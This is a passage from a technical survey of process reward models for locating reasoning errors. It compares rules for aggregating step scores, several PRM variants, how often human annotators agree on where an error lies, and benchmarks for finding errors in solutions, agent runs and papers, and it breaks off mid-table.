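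Teja and colleagues attribute the gap to boundary shifts of one or two tokens. Such shifts may account for the 8.5 points lost between the two thresholds, but they can't explain why more than half of the passages fail at an IoU threshold of 0.3. At that threshold, a two-token shift prevents a match only if the passage is at most three tokens long. The span figures are also inconsistent. A separate analysis reports 0.82 at a minimum IoU of 0.5, but the main results give 0.444 at the same threshold.

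### AdaptiveStep: cutting the text where confidence is low

A developer can also cut the response into pieces first and then score each piece, instead of building spans from token scores. Most PRMs cut at fixed markers such as line breaks. *AdaptiveStep* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) cuts where the model that wrote the response was unsure. A step ends at any token that the model chose with a probability below a threshold, set so that 2% of tokens fall below it. In a 300-token answer, that makes about six cuts.

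Only 2.7% of the cuts in mathematical solutions fell on line breaks. Mathematical expressions contained 3.85% of the tokens but 21% of the cuts. In code, 80% of the cuts were in comments, which made up only 19% of the tokens. Most of these comments planned the lines that followed.

This method should suit errors where the model gave the wrong token a low probability. If that token is the wrong "6", the step ends there and the PRM scores the text at that point. A wrong token with a high probability would lie somewhere inside a longer step.

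Liu and colleagues labelled the pieces with rollouts, trained their PRMs on these labels and had them choose among 64 answers to each GSM8K problem, scoring each answer by its lowest step score. They did not test the PRMs against marked errors. The table shows how often the chosen answer was correct when they took the scores at low-confidence tokens or at five random positions.

| PRM built on | Scores at low-confidence tokens (%) | Scores at random positions (%) |
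|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 90.5 | 90.2 |
| Mistral-7B | 85.8 | 87.0 |

The position of the scores therefore hardly mattered for choosing answers. A second test came closer to judging single tokens: whenever the writing model's prediction of the next token was uncertain, the PRM chose among the most likely candidates. With the Llama-based PRM, this raised the accuracy of one Mistral model from 77.1% to 79.5% on GSM8K and from 25.0% to 28.6% on MATH-500. With Math-Shepherd, which was trained on whole steps, the same model's accuracy fell from 77.1% to 75.7% on GSM8K and rose from 25.0% to 27.6% on MATH-500.

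Any PRM that scores steps also depends on where the steps begin and end. In *The Bidirectional Process Reward Model*, Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2025) merged and split steps in ProcessBench and inserted noise, and the scores of ordinary PRMs fell by an average of 7.5% of their original value. (This is not the Zhang group behind Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B.)

### Nine ways to get one score

Judging a whole response requires a single number. The step scores below run from 0 to 1, and a high score means the step is probably sound. The table applies nine aggregation rules to three invented answers. The first answer has twenty sound steps, each scoring 0.95. The second has four steps and the third has twenty. In both, one faulty step somewhere before the last scores 0.50, and the rest score 0.95.

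| Rule | Definition | 20 sound steps | 4 steps, one faulty | 20 steps, one faulty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum | The lowest score | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Product | All scores multiplied together | 0.36 | 0.43 | 0.19 |
| Geometric mean | The *T*-th root of the product of *T* scores | 0.95 | 0.81 | 0.92 |
| Mean | The sum divided by *T* | 0.95 | 0.84 | 0.93 |
| Last score | The score of the final step | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
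| Low quantile | The score a tenth of the way up from the lowest | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.95 |
| Mean of the lowest tenth | The average of the lowest 10% of scores | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.73 |
| Trimmed mean | The mean without the highest and lowest tenth | 0.95 | 0.84 | 0.95 |
| Soft minimum | A weighted mean in which low scores count more | 0.95 | 0.51 | 0.58 |

With four scores, the low quantile and the lowest tenth each use only one score, and the trimmed mean drops none. The soft minimum gives each score *s* a weight proportional to e^(−*s*/α), with α = 0.1 here. This is the formula that the weakest-link method uses in training, applied to the chance that a step is sound instead of the chance of an error.

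The product ranks the faulty four-step answer above the sound twenty-step answer, with scores of 0.43 and 0.36. The minimum ranks them correctly, at 0.50 and 0.95. The product would be right if the scores were accurate probabilities, because one in twenty steps scored 0.95 would then be wrong, and the long answer would contain an error 64% of the time. But many PRMs score sound steps slightly below 1, so the product shrinks as an answer gets longer, even when every step is sound.

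The mean and the geometric mean have no such bias against long answers, but they dilute the effect of a single error. The faulty twenty-step answer scores 0.93 and 0.92, respectively, so it would rank above a sound answer that scores 0.90 at every step.

### Is one low score an error or a mistake by the PRM?

An outlier among a PRM's scores may mark the error the reader is looking for, because one faulty span in an otherwise sound answer produces one extreme score. Robust statistics often discard outliers as likely measurement mistakes, so they can hide such an error. For example, the trimmed mean drops the 0.50 from the faulty twenty-step answer and returns 0.95, the same as for the sound answer.

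The minimum has the opposite weakness because it depends entirely on one score, which may be the PRM's worst mistake. The scores in the last column could also come from a sound answer in which the PRM misjudged one step, and the minimum would still be 0.50.

A low step score is weaker evidence of an error in a long answer than in a short one. Suppose a PRM gives low scores to 90% of faulty steps and 2% of sound ones, and that 30% of answers contain exactly one faulty step and the rest contain none. An answer with at least one low score is then faulty 83% of the time if it has four steps, but 55% of the time if it has twenty, because more sound steps can score low by accident. Rejecting every answer with a low score would discard 8% of sound four-step answers and 33% of sound twenty-step ones. DeepConf's lowest-window score depends on length in a similar way.

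The mean of the lowest tenth is a compromise, and DeepConf uses a version of it. It works better for steps than for tokens. In a 300-token answer, the lowest tenth contains 30 tokens. If the wrong "6" scores 0.10 and the other 29 score 0.95, their mean is 0.92, so the error barely lowers the mean.

The rules also differ in how well they locate the problem. The minimum is the score of a single step, so it points to that step. Taking the negative log of the product splits it into a contribution of −ln *s* from each step, which is 0.69 for a score of 0.50 and 0.05 for a score of 0.95. The faulty step contributes 82% of the total in the four-step answer but only 42% in the twenty-step one, where most of the total comes from sound steps.

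### Which rule suits which scores?

Multiplying step scores makes sense when each score is the chance that a step is correct, but not when each score is the chance of reaching the right answer from that point. If that chance is 0.7 after each of five steps, the answer still has a 70% chance of being right, but the product is 0.17 because multiplying counts the same doubt five times. The last score already takes the whole solution into account.

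Experiments mostly agree with this reasoning. Zhang and colleagues found that choosing answers by the last score worked significantly better than using the product or the minimum for PRMs trained on rollout labels. *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally can be More Effective* (2024) found the same with soft rollout labels. *Easy-to-Hard Generalization* (2024) found that the last score worked much better with Math-Shepherd-style labels than with human labels.

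Using only the last score treats a PRM as an outcome reward model. This can work well for judging the whole response, but it ignores the earlier scores, which could locate an error.

Lightman and colleagues found only minor differences between the product and the minimum for PRMs trained on human labels. They chose the product, although they noted its slight bias against solutions with more steps. Gadetsky and colleagues tested the unsupervised PRM with answers from three language models and found that the last score and the product differed by at most one point on average.

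The best rule also depends on how the scores are used. According to *Easy-to-Hard Generalization*, the minimum works well for picking the single best answer, and the product works well for weighted voting, in which each solution's score is added to the total for its final answer. Ding and colleagues got better results from weighted voting with minimum scores than from picking the solution with the highest minimum.

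No rule for combining scores is best in every case. *Limits of PRM-Guided Tree Search for Mathematical Reasoning with LLMs* (2025) compared six rules and several search methods on 23 data sets. The last score and the product were each best on five data sets, the minimum on four and the mean on two. Over all the data, the minimum correlated most strongly with whether an answer was correct.

*Grounding the Score* (2026), which scores reasoning about images, found the geometric mean best or nearly best. It also tried scoring by location alone, dividing the position of the first step judged wrong by the number of steps. The pens response would score 2/4, or 0.5, and a response with no steps judged wrong would score 1. This rule gives a late error a higher score than an early one, even though both make the solution wrong.

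### Scoring the steps in both directions

Most PRMs score a step without seeing what follows. BiPRM, the model that Zhang, Gao and colleagues introduced, also reads the steps in reverse order and blends the two scores:

score = *g* × forward score + (1 − *g*) × backward score

A small network computes *g* for each step. The backward score tends to get more weight early in the solution, where the forward score is based on little context, and the forward score gets more weight near the end.

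In one example, a sequence starts at 1 and each term is twice the previous one plus 1. Step 2 wrongly guesses that the *n*-th term is 2*n* − 1, and step 4 gives a false proof of this formula. Step 2 had a forward score of 1.00, a backward score of 0.29 and a blended score of 0.31. The lowest blended score was 0.01, at step 4. Using the minimum blended score would correctly reject the solution but place the first error at step 4. Taking the first step with a blended score below 0.5 would correctly place it at step 2.

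On ProcessBench, a 1.5-billion-parameter BiPRM averaged 30.2 across three training methods, compared with 24.6 for forward scores alone. Reading the steps twice nearly doubles the computation, but the two readings can run in parallel, so scoring a solution took only 5% longer.

The paper also compared four aggregation rules for choosing among up to 128 answers, averaging the results over 54 combinations of base model, training method, answer source and test.

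| Rule | Average accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Mean | 47.45 |
| Minimum | 47.34 |
| Product | 47.01 |
| Maximum | 45.88 |

Zhang, Gao and colleagues kept the minimum, reasoning that one error invalidates a proof. The mean scored 0.11 points higher, but that gap is too small to decide between the two rules. Surprisingly, the maximum, which uses only the best step's score, was less than two points behind, possibly because the backward reading lets even a good step's score reflect problems elsewhere in the solution. A test in which the maximum does so well can't show which rule is best at detecting a single bad step.

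### StrictPRMBench: does deleting a step change the choice?

If every step score is below 1 and the remaining scores stay the same, deleting a step raises the product of the scores, even when the solution needed that step. For example, with scores of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.9, deleting the third step raises the product from about 0.45 to about 0.65.

| Deleted step | Product | Geometric mean | Minimum |
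|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.45 | 0.82 | 0.70 |
| The step with 0.7 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.80 |
| A step with 0.9 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.70 |

Deleting a step raises the geometric mean only if the step's score was below that mean, and raises the minimum only if that step alone had the lowest score. The product, geometric mean and minimum all reward removing the weakest step, but the product rewards it most. In practice, the PRM rescores the shortened solution and may give lower scores to later steps that depend on the missing one.

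*StrictPRMBench* (Zheng, 2026) measured how often such deletions change which answer a rule chooses. (This is not the Zheng group that created ProcessBench.) The benchmark has 32 answers to each mathematics problem. Zheng deleted one step from an answer, replaced another answer in the set with the shortened version, and checked whether the rule's choice changed. The tests used seven scoring models on both GSM8K and MATH-500, for 14 combinations.

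The product's choice changed more often than the geometric mean's in all 14, by an average of 9.65 percentage points (95% interval 8.46 to 10.86). It also changed more often than the minimum's choice, by 10.11 points, and the last score's, by 12.70 points. Some changes could have occurred because the edited answer replaced a rule's original choice. Excluding those cases, the difference between the product and the geometric mean was 9.86 points.

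The size of the effect depends on the scoring model, ranging from 0.007 for a 7B Qwen PRM on GSM8K to 0.267 for a small reward model that was not originally designed to score steps. Eleven of the 14 differences were statistically significant. After excluding the replaced choices, the evidence for the Qwen PRM was inconclusive on both tests.

A deletion may remove only a redundant restatement, so a changed choice isn't necessarily worse. On the unedited answers, the two rules had nearly the same accuracy with the Qwen PRM. Each chose a correct answer to 447 of 500 GSM8K problems, and on MATH-500 the product got 372 of 500 right and the geometric mean got 369. Yet they chose different solutions to 121 of the GSM8K problems and 216 of the MATH-500 problems. Accuracy alone does not show whether the reasoning in those solutions was sound.

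Zheng also reports human judgements of 200 cases in which the rules disagreed after a deletion. Most judges preferred the geometric mean's choice in 113 cases, preferred the product's in one, and had no preference in 84. These cases were not a random sample, and the solutions differed in length, so the result does not show how often the product would make a worse choice in ordinary use.

### BetaPRM: discounting uncertain scores

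None of these rules takes account of how reliable each score is. BetaPRM, the model in *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability*, gives two numbers for each step. The first, μ, is the estimated success probability. The second, the concentration κ, measures how firm that estimate is, roughly as if it came from κ rollouts. Together they describe a beta distribution, a curve that shows how plausible each success probability from 0 to 1 is. Its standard deviation is

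σ = √(μ(1 − μ)/(κ + 1))

and the adjusted score is μ − λσ, where λ sets the size of the penalty for uncertainty. With μ = 0.8 and λ = 0.5, the results are:

| κ | σ | Adjusted score |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.18 | 0.71 |
| 99 | 0.04 | 0.78 |

At a threshold of 0.75, the rule would flag the first step but not the second, even though both have the same estimated chance of success.

The training data record how many of 16 rollouts succeeded after each step. The usual soft label for 12 successes would be 0.75, although a true probability of 0.65 or 0.85 could easily produce the same count. BetaPRM instead learns to give the observed count a high probability. An estimate far from the observed share has a higher loss if it is firm than if it is vague. A further penalty discourages a high κ where μ differs from the observed share.

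The adjustment made little difference to finding faulty steps. On VisualProcessBench, a set of problems with images and human step labels, the overall F1 with λ = 0.5 was close to that of an ordinary PRM:

| Base model | Ordinary PRM | BetaPRM |
|---|---|---|
| InternVL3-14B | 61.90 | 61.90 |
| InternVL3-8B | 60.69 | 61.85 |
| InternVL2.5-8B | 61.54 | 60.97 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 62.23 | 62.91 |

BetaPRM did better at choosing among 16 answers, where it beat an ordinary PRM by 1.3 to 3.4 points on average. But it used a different rule, which takes the mean of μ and subtracts a penalty for the share of steps whose σ exceeds a limit. For example, if the mean is 0.80, three of ten steps exceed the limit and the penalty weight is 0.5, the score is 0.80 − 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.65. The researchers chose the weight and limit from 15 combinations, while the ordinary PRM used a plain mean with nothing to tune.

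They also used the two numbers to decide where to restart a doubtful solution. The method returns to the first step where μ − σ is below 0.3, keeps the text before it and samples new continuations. If no step falls that low, it restarts at the step with the largest σ, where the PRM's score is least certain, though this may not be where the solution is wrong. Sampling stops early once one answer is clearly ahead.

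This used 17% to 34% fewer tokens than always sampling 16 full answers and was slightly more accurate on all four tests. Accuracy was lower when an ordinary PRM guided the restarts, with √(μ(1 − μ)) replacing the learned σ. That comparison changed the PRM as well as the measure of uncertainty, so it does not show how much of the benefit came from κ.

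## Do the flags fall where people say the error is?

Flags often miss the place people mark, but people also disagree about where the error is. Two readers usually agree on whether a solution contains an error, but they agree much less often on which step or words are wrong. A detector's match with one person's marks is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how well a second person would match them.

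### Do people agree on the faulty step?

*The Answer Is Not the Argument*, the physics study from September 2026, tested this with trained annotators. It collected 237 numbered solutions to 79 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each wrote one solution per question, and the models made all the errors themselves.

For a pilot, the lead author prepared nine worked examples and a training video. Six annotators then independently marked 18 other solutions.

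| Question | Agreement between pairs of annotators (%) |
|---|---|
| Is the final answer right? | 93.0 |
| Does the solution contain an error? | 85.9 |
| Which step is the first error? | 43.4 |
| The same, allowing a difference of one step | 64.3 |

In a small pilot, two people with the same instructions agreed on which step contained the error less than half the time. The largest source of disagreement was exploratory reasoning, where a solution tries an approach and then drops it. Before the main study, the researchers settled this with a rule that dropping an approach is not an error, but a false statement made along the way is.

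In the main study, physicists marked 174 of the 237 solutions. Separately, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 marked all 237 in a structured debate. The physicists and the models agreed on whether there was an error in 79.3% of the 174 solutions. Where both named a faulty step, they named the same one 51.4% of the time, compared with 15.1% for steps chosen at random. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, their agreement on the step is (0.514 − 0.151)/(1 − 0.151), or 0.43.

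The lead author then resolved the disagreements without seeing which side had proposed which label. The final standard has 107 faulty solutions, 24 of which reach the right answer. For 16 of those 24, the lead author decided the label, so the standard is least certain for errors that leave the answer correct.

Zheng and colleagues handled disagreement differently when they built ProcessBench. Three experts with doctoral-level mathematics marked each solution. If they disagreed, a fourth expert marked it, and then a fifth if needed, until three had given the same answer. Zheng and colleagues discarded roughly 30% of solutions, most of them because no three of the five experts agreed.

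The table shows how often the first three experts agreed on the solutions that remained.

| Portion of ProcessBench | Faulty solutions (%) | Fault-free solutions (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 66.7 | 95.9 |
| MATH | 59.4 | 91.9 |
| OlympiadBench | 52.8 | 85.0 |
| Omni-MATH | 47.8 | 80.1 |

Over the whole benchmark, the first three experts all agreed on about 66% of the solutions, or only about 46% if we count the discarded ones. Three people are less likely to all agree than two, so these figures can't be compared directly with the pairwise ones from the physics pilot. The experts also had the reference solutions and answers, which Zheng and colleagues gave them because they hesitated when they were unsure how to solve a problem.

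ProcessBench therefore tests PRMs on solutions where experts agreed on where the error was. Its scores probably overstate how well a PRM's flags would match one expert's marks on solutions that weren't selected for agreement.

### Do people agree on the faulty words?

Annotators' agreement on spans varies widely with the task. For *RAGTruth* (2024), a collection of responses based on supplied material, two annotators independently marked each response. They agreed on 91.8% of responses and 78.8% of spans. Their task was fairly well defined, because the source text was shown next to the responses.

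Annotators can agree on a label that is wrong. *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (2026) asked annotators whether each sentence of a response was faithful to a source. After two rounds of training, individual annotators were right about 77% of the time. When two annotators agreed, they were right 89% of the time.

Sometimes people don't even agree that there is an error. In *SemEval-2024 Shared Task 6* (2024), a competition on detecting hallucinations, five annotators judged whether a reference text supported each output, and many of the votes were closely split.

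The following year's competition, Mu-SHROOM, required entrants to mark the exact spans. In *UCSC at SemEval-2025 Task 3* (2025), one competing team marked the English validation set by hand and compared its marks with the official ones. The average IoU was 0.43, with individual annotators scoring from 0.37 to 0.48. The team's best automatic system reached 0.57.

That does not show that the system was better than people at finding errors. The team's annotators did not have the exact reference texts behind the official marks, and they may have followed different guidelines. A system tuned against the official marks can also learn the official annotators' habits, such as how many words they usually include in a mark.

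The team responded to the disagreement with a measure called MaxIoU, which compares a flag with each official annotator's marks and keeps the best match. This is reasonable when several marks are defensible, but it also gives full credit for matching an annotator who was mistaken.

People also differ in how much text they mark around an error, so two people can agree on the mistake while the spans they mark have a low IoU. *Enoki* describes a Mu-SHROOM question about how far back collage techniques can be traced, where the contradiction is only a small part of the marked phrase.

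Agreement is higher when annotators can see what has changed. For *Halluverse-M^3* (2026), annotators compared an original text with an edited version and judged whether the edit had introduced a hallucination. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was as high as 0.83. But the comparison showed them where to look, so this score doesn't measure how well they would agree on where an error is in an ordinary response.

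### Translation errors: people against people, and models against people

Translation research has the most direct comparisons, because several people often mark the same text. *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* (Almaghout, Federmann and Gao, 2026) compared people with four models on data from WMT, an annual machine translation conference. The 2023 data cover two language pairs and the 2025 data cover 14.

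| F1 for error spans | Two people | A model and a person |
|---|---|---|
| 2023, any overlap | 0.51 | 0.39 to 0.44 |
| 2023, shared characters | 0.43 | 0.27 to 0.39 |
| 2025, any overlap | 0.45 | 0.30 to 0.31 |
| 2025, shared characters | 0.43 | 0.16 to 0.18 |

Two people's marks had an F1 of only about 0.5 against each other, even when an overlap of one character counted as a match. A model's F1 of 0.44 on the 2023 data is therefore not far below a second person's. On the 2025 data, the models' marks overlap with a person's less than half as much as two people's marks overlap with each other, so human disagreement can't explain the whole gap.

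The gap was even larger in the official 2025 competition. The organisers had two sets of human marks for most language pairs, so they could score one person's marks as if they came from a competing system (Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues, 2025, *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems*). They scored marks by shared characters, giving half credit when the span was correct but the severity was wrong. According to Almaghout and colleagues, people scored 47% and the best systems scored 9% to 13%.

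On the 2023 data, people agreed more about major errors (F1 of 0.45) than minor ones (0.33), and least about which passages had no errors (0.10). The passages are long and many of the translations are nearly perfect, so one person may mark a slightly awkward phrase that another would accept.

Human marks can be unreliable. In another data set, Almaghout and colleagues compared quality scores calculated from the marks on translations into Hindi and Thai. The two rounds of human annotation agreed at chance level or worse, while Gemini 2.5 Flash agreed much better with one round than with the other. Almaghout and colleagues suspect that one round was faulty. A developer who had only that round would think the detector was at fault.

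How a model reports an error's location also matters. When Almaghout and colleagues asked models for the start and end positions of each error, at least 80% of the positions did not match the words the same model had quoted. The team had to search for the quoted words instead, because using the reported positions would have measured the models' ability to count characters.

The human standard also depends on who marks the errors. *LLMs as Span Annotators* (2025) found that models could match the agreement among crowdworkers who had passed a qualification test. Matching the agreement among experts in a subject such as physics would be harder.

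### How often do prompted models find the faulty physics step?

In the physics study, eight language models read each solution without seeing the correct answer and reported the first false step, if there was one. The models were prompted critics, not PRMs, and ranged from the fairly small Qwen3-32B to Anthropic's Fable 5. The table shows where their flags fell on the 107 faulty solutions.

| Result | Share (%) |
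|---|---|
| Flag on the first faulty step | 26.1 |
| Flag on an earlier step | 14.7 |
| Flag on a later step | 20.9 |
| No flag, or no step named | 38.3 |

The most common failure was missing the error altogether. When a model did name a step in a faulty solution, it named the right one 42% of the time (26.1/61.7), not far below the 51.4% agreement between the physicists and the two debating models. The comparison is rough, partly because one of the eight models flagged almost everything, but it suggests that missed errors account for much of the poor overall result.

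Some of the correct flags must be luck. If a model flagged the same solutions but picked the step at random, it would be right about 8% of the time. The researchers measure skill as

skill = (*L* − *L*_chance) / (1 − *L*_chance)

where *L* is the share of faulty solutions with a flag on the right step and *L*_chance is the share expected from random placement. This gives (0.261 − 0.077)/(1 − 0.077), or about 0.20.

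If a flag one step away from the error also counts as correct, the success rate rises from 26% to 37%, but the chance rate rises from 8% to 21%, so the skill stays at about 0.20. The models' wrong flags therefore fell next to the error about as often as chance would predict.

Unclear labels explain part of the low score. On the 19 faulty solutions where the physicists and the debating models both chose the step marked in the final standard, the eight models found it 38.2% of the time. These are probably also the clearest errors, and the models still missed or misplaced them most of the time.

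Individual models varied widely around these averages. Fable 5 flagged 73% of the faulty solutions and only 4% of the fault-free ones. DeepSeek V4 Flash flagged 97% of the faulty solutions but also 92% of the fault-free ones, so its flags gave almost no information about whether a solution was sound.

Supplying the correct answer improved detection more than localisation. The share of errors missed fell by 22 percentage points, while the share flagged at the right step rose by 12.

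The researchers also showed the models one step at a time and hid the rest, which is closer to how most PRMs work. The share of errors placed on the right step fell from 26.1% to 19.6%, and missed errors rose from 38.3% to 42.2%. Hiding the later steps may not be the only cause of the worse results, because this set-up also requires a separate decision for every step. A trained PRM might do better or worse than these models. ProcessBench remains the main test of PRMs against human marks, though it favors clearer cases, as described above.

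### Finding the first error in an agent's actions

In *AgentProcessBench*, Fan, Chen and colleagues (2026) collected human labels for 8,509 steps in 1,000 runs by tool-using agents. The labels classify each step as correct and useful, neutral, or wrong. A neutral step is reasonable but makes little difference, such as opening a valid link that turns out to be unavailable. Once an agent makes an error, later steps that depend on it also count as wrong until the agent corrects the error or moves on to something unrelated.

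Two annotators independently labelled each run and agreed on 89.1% of the steps, with a kappa of 0.767. These two figures imply they would have agreed on about 53% of steps by chance. The rule about dependent steps probably raises agreement, because two people who agree on an early error will usually agree on the steps that follow from it.

The annotators also saw labels from three language models, which could have influenced them. To check this, Fan and colleagues had a different group label 100 of the runs without the model labels. The new labels matched the original ones on 84.06% of steps. Fan and colleagues conclude that the model labels mostly made the work easier and did not introduce much bias. The five-point difference is small, but we can't tell how much of it comes from removing the model labels and how much from changing the annotators.

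Of 20 models prompted to label the steps, Gemini 3 Flash Preview in its thinking mode did best. It labelled 81.6% of the steps correctly but correctly identified the first error in only 65.8% of the runs. The table shows its results and the average run length for each of the four sources of tasks.

| Source of tasks | Steps per run | Steps labelled correctly (%) | First error correct (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
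| HotpotQA (questions that need several facts) | 3.6 | 75.8 | 70.4 |
| GAIA (research questions) | 6.5 | 79.7 | 65.2 |
| BFCL (tool use over several turns) | 10.4 | 81.8 | 64.0 |
| τ²-Bench (long conversations) | 14.2 | 83.4 | 63.6 |

As runs get longer, the model labels more steps correctly but identifies the first error less often. The rule about dependent steps can produce this pattern. Suppose an agent makes an error at step 4 of a 14-step run, and every later step depends on it. A model that puts the first error at step 5 labels 13 of the 14 steps correctly, or 93%, but misidentifies the first error.

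The 65.8% also comes from a more lenient measure than ProcessBench's, because it counts an error-free run as correct when the model flags nothing. A model that never flagged anything would get credit for every error-free run but would score 0 on ProcessBench. Fan and colleagues don't report how often two people agree on the first error, so we don't know how far 65.8% is below human level.

The strongest models called too many steps correct, and they had the most trouble with neutral steps. Whether a web search was useful may depend on what the agent does with the results several steps later, so a neutral step is hard to judge when it happens.

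### Errors planted in scientific papers

A researcher who plants an error knows where it is and doesn't need people to mark it. In *FLAWS*, Xi, Rao and colleagues (2025) used Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT 5 to alter machine-learning papers so that one of each paper's main claims no longer held. Five models then read each of the 713 altered papers and returned up to ten suspect excerpts, with the most serious first.

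| Model | Error in the top 3 excerpts (%) | Error in the top 10 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT 5 | 19.2 | 39.1 |
| DeepSeek Reasoner v3.1 | 16.3 | 35.2 |
| Grok 4 | 16.3 | 23.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 12.6 | 21.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 15.7 | 19.8 |

A reader who checked all ten of GPT 5's excerpts would find the planted error in about two papers out of five. The numbers are low partly by design. Xi and colleagues had the model that planted each error try to find it, and discarded the error if the model succeeded. After all the filters for invalid or easy errors, only 39% of Gemini's errors and 7% of GPT 5's remained. So GPT 5 and Gemini were tested partly on errors they had already failed to find. A model could also lose credit for reporting a real flaw in the original paper, although Xi and colleagues reduced this risk by using only papers accepted by a leading conference. All five models date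 from 2025, and newer ones may do better.

Human annotators judged 90% of a sample of Gemini's errors and 97% of a sample of GPT 5's to be real scientific errors. They also judged whether the models' excerpts had identified the planted error. Two annotators disagreed on 32 of 285 such judgements, and their Krippendorff's alpha was 0.73, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. When the annotators agreed, the automatic scoring nearly always matched their verdict.

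This is good evidence that the scoring works. But the annotators already knew what the planted error was and only had to compare it with an excerpt, so their agreement doesn't show that people would have found the errors themselves or marked the same passages.

### Error tokens that people approved

Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) needed to locate errors even more precisely in *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild*. Their method explains why a model chose a wrong token over a better one, so they first had to find the earliest wrong token in each of several hundred failed responses. Four language models independently proposed a token, and people checked any token that at least two of them proposed.

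| Test | Two or more models chose the same token (%) | The same, within three tokens (%) | People approved the choice (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval (following instructions) | 74.3 | 89.2 | 90.1 |
| MATH | 56.0 | 88.0 | 86.4 |
| EvalPlus (computer code) | 57.4 | 86.7 | 97.3 |

The approval rates are for proposals that agreed to within three tokens. The models agreed far more often than they would by chance, which is below 8% on all three tests. But requiring only two of the four models to agree is a weak requirement. Four models form six pairs, so if exactly one pair agreed on each response, the table would show 100% even though the average pair agreed only 17% of the time.

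The approval rates also leave out the responses on which no two models agreed. On MATH, 88.0% of responses had a proposal and people approved 86.4% of those, so about 76% of all responses had a token that at least two models proposed and people accepted. Code was harder than it looks from its 97.3% approval rate, because Tan and colleagues excluded the 43.3% of code failures for which they could not identify a single error token.

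They also required a better token that would make the response succeed when put in the same place. They could not find one for 37.7% of the MATH failures and 67.3% of the IFEval failures. This shows that a token can satisfy a human checker without being the only thing that has to change. The tokens may still have been correctly identified, since the models that wrote these responses were small and might have failed again for another reason.

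### What each kind of agreement supports

Claims that flags "agree with people" can rest on three quite different tests.

| Test | Claim it supports | Question it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| People mark the error without seeing the flag | The flag falls where a reader would put the error | Whether the reader is right |
| People approve or reject a flag they are shown | The flagged place is a defensible choice | Whether they would have chosen it themselves, and what the flags missed |
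| The flag matches another model's label | The detector reproduces that model's labels | Whether people would accept those labels |

Independent marking is the strictest of these tests, and detectors usually do worst on it. For example, Lin and colleagues' critical tokens usually missed the exact spot people had marked. This test also matters most when the aim is to direct a reader to the error.

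Approval is easier to get than independent agreement because a solution can have more than one acceptable location for the first error. In the physics study, two neighbouring steps were often both defensible. If half of readers would choose one step and half the other, two independent readers would agree 50% of the time, but a reader who saw a flag on either step might approve it every time.

Seeing a flag can also influence the person checking it. *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?* (2026) asked people to settle disagreements between human annotators and language models about hallucinations. The adjudicators usually sided with the model, especially when it gave detailed reasons and pointed to specific spans. The models may have been right more often, but people who have seen a detailed case for one answer can no longer tell us what they would have marked without it.

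TokenHD's reference labels scored 4.63 out of 5 for mathematics and science in a test of this kind, in which the raters also had help from Gemini 3.1 Pro. Min and colleagues asked them separately whether the marked spans contained errors (4.69) and whether the marks covered the main errors (4.57). These ratings suggest that the labels are reasonable, but they don't show that people would have marked the same tokens. The raters also judged the labels from GPT-5 and o3, not the detector's own flags.

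TokenHD's F1 comes from the third test, so it reflects human judgement only to the extent that the labelling models agree with people. On Fan and colleagues' agent runs, the three models whose labels the annotators saw matched the final human labels on only 66.9% to 72.1% of steps. A detector that exactly reproduced the best model's labels would still disagree with the human labels on 27.9% of steps.

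## Which errors cannot be tied to one span?

Some errors can't be tied to one span. A contradiction involves two passages, and an omission leaves no text to flag. Most token and step scorers also process text from left to right, so a later sentence that contradicts or repairs an earlier one can't change the earlier score.

### Something left out

Suppose the response to "Solve *x*² = 9" is "*x* = 3, because 3² = 9". Every statement is true, but the solution *x* = −3 is missing. A left-to-right scorer has no basis for a low score at "*x* = 3", since the second solution might still follow. The omission becomes clear only at the last token, so the low score would have to fall there, on a token that isn't wrong. Flagging the question would be more useful, because it shows what the answer should contain. An omission can even raise a response's score, for example when the score is the product of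 step scores and a needed step is deleted.

Omissions can also be hard to notice without knowing the subject. In *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors in Scholarly Question-Answering* (2026), experts faulted an answer for leaving out exponential scaling, the main limitation behind all the other computational concerns.

Language models often miss omissions even when they read the whole response. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) tested language models that compare the transcript of a medical consultation with an AI-written clinical note. They removed a fact from some notes and added or altered content in others, then checked whether the judge scored the flawed note below the intact one. Eight versions of the judge did so for 79% to 94% of the additions and alterations but only 50% to 63% of the omissions, where 50% is chance.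 People may not share this weakness. Fox and colleagues cite a study of patient messages in which physicians caught omissions about as often as other planted errors.

*AbsenceBench* (2025) suggests that language models may miss omissions because attention draws on other tokens, and a gap has no token. Putting a placeholder at each gap made the omissions much easier to detect, but a reviewer can't do this without already knowing where the gaps are.

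### Two statements that contradict each other

A biography says that a chemist was born in 1950 and, ten paragraphs later, that she turned 30 in 1990. Either statement could be true, but not both. A left-to-right scorer can detect the conflict only at the second statement, so it flags that one even if the birth date is the mistake. The backward half of a bidirectional PRM would instead flag the first statement, even if the second is the mistake. Without outside evidence, the flag should cover both statements.

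PathFinder-PRM, the model in *Error Typing for Smarter Rewards* (2025), scores each step given the question and all earlier steps. It gives a separate probability for "consistency errors", which include conflicts with an earlier step. This probability can signal a conflict but does not identify the statement that the step conflicts with.

Rewarding steps one at a time might encourage contradictions. Palandye, Glick and Kaul (2026), in *Reward Granularity in RLVR*, trained a 0.5-billion-parameter model on grade-school problems. Their process reward was the share of steps that matched a calculation in the reference solution, minus a penalty for very long solutions. Their outcome reward depended only on the final answer.

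| Reward | Correct answers (%) | Solutions with valid reasoning (%) |
|---|---|---|
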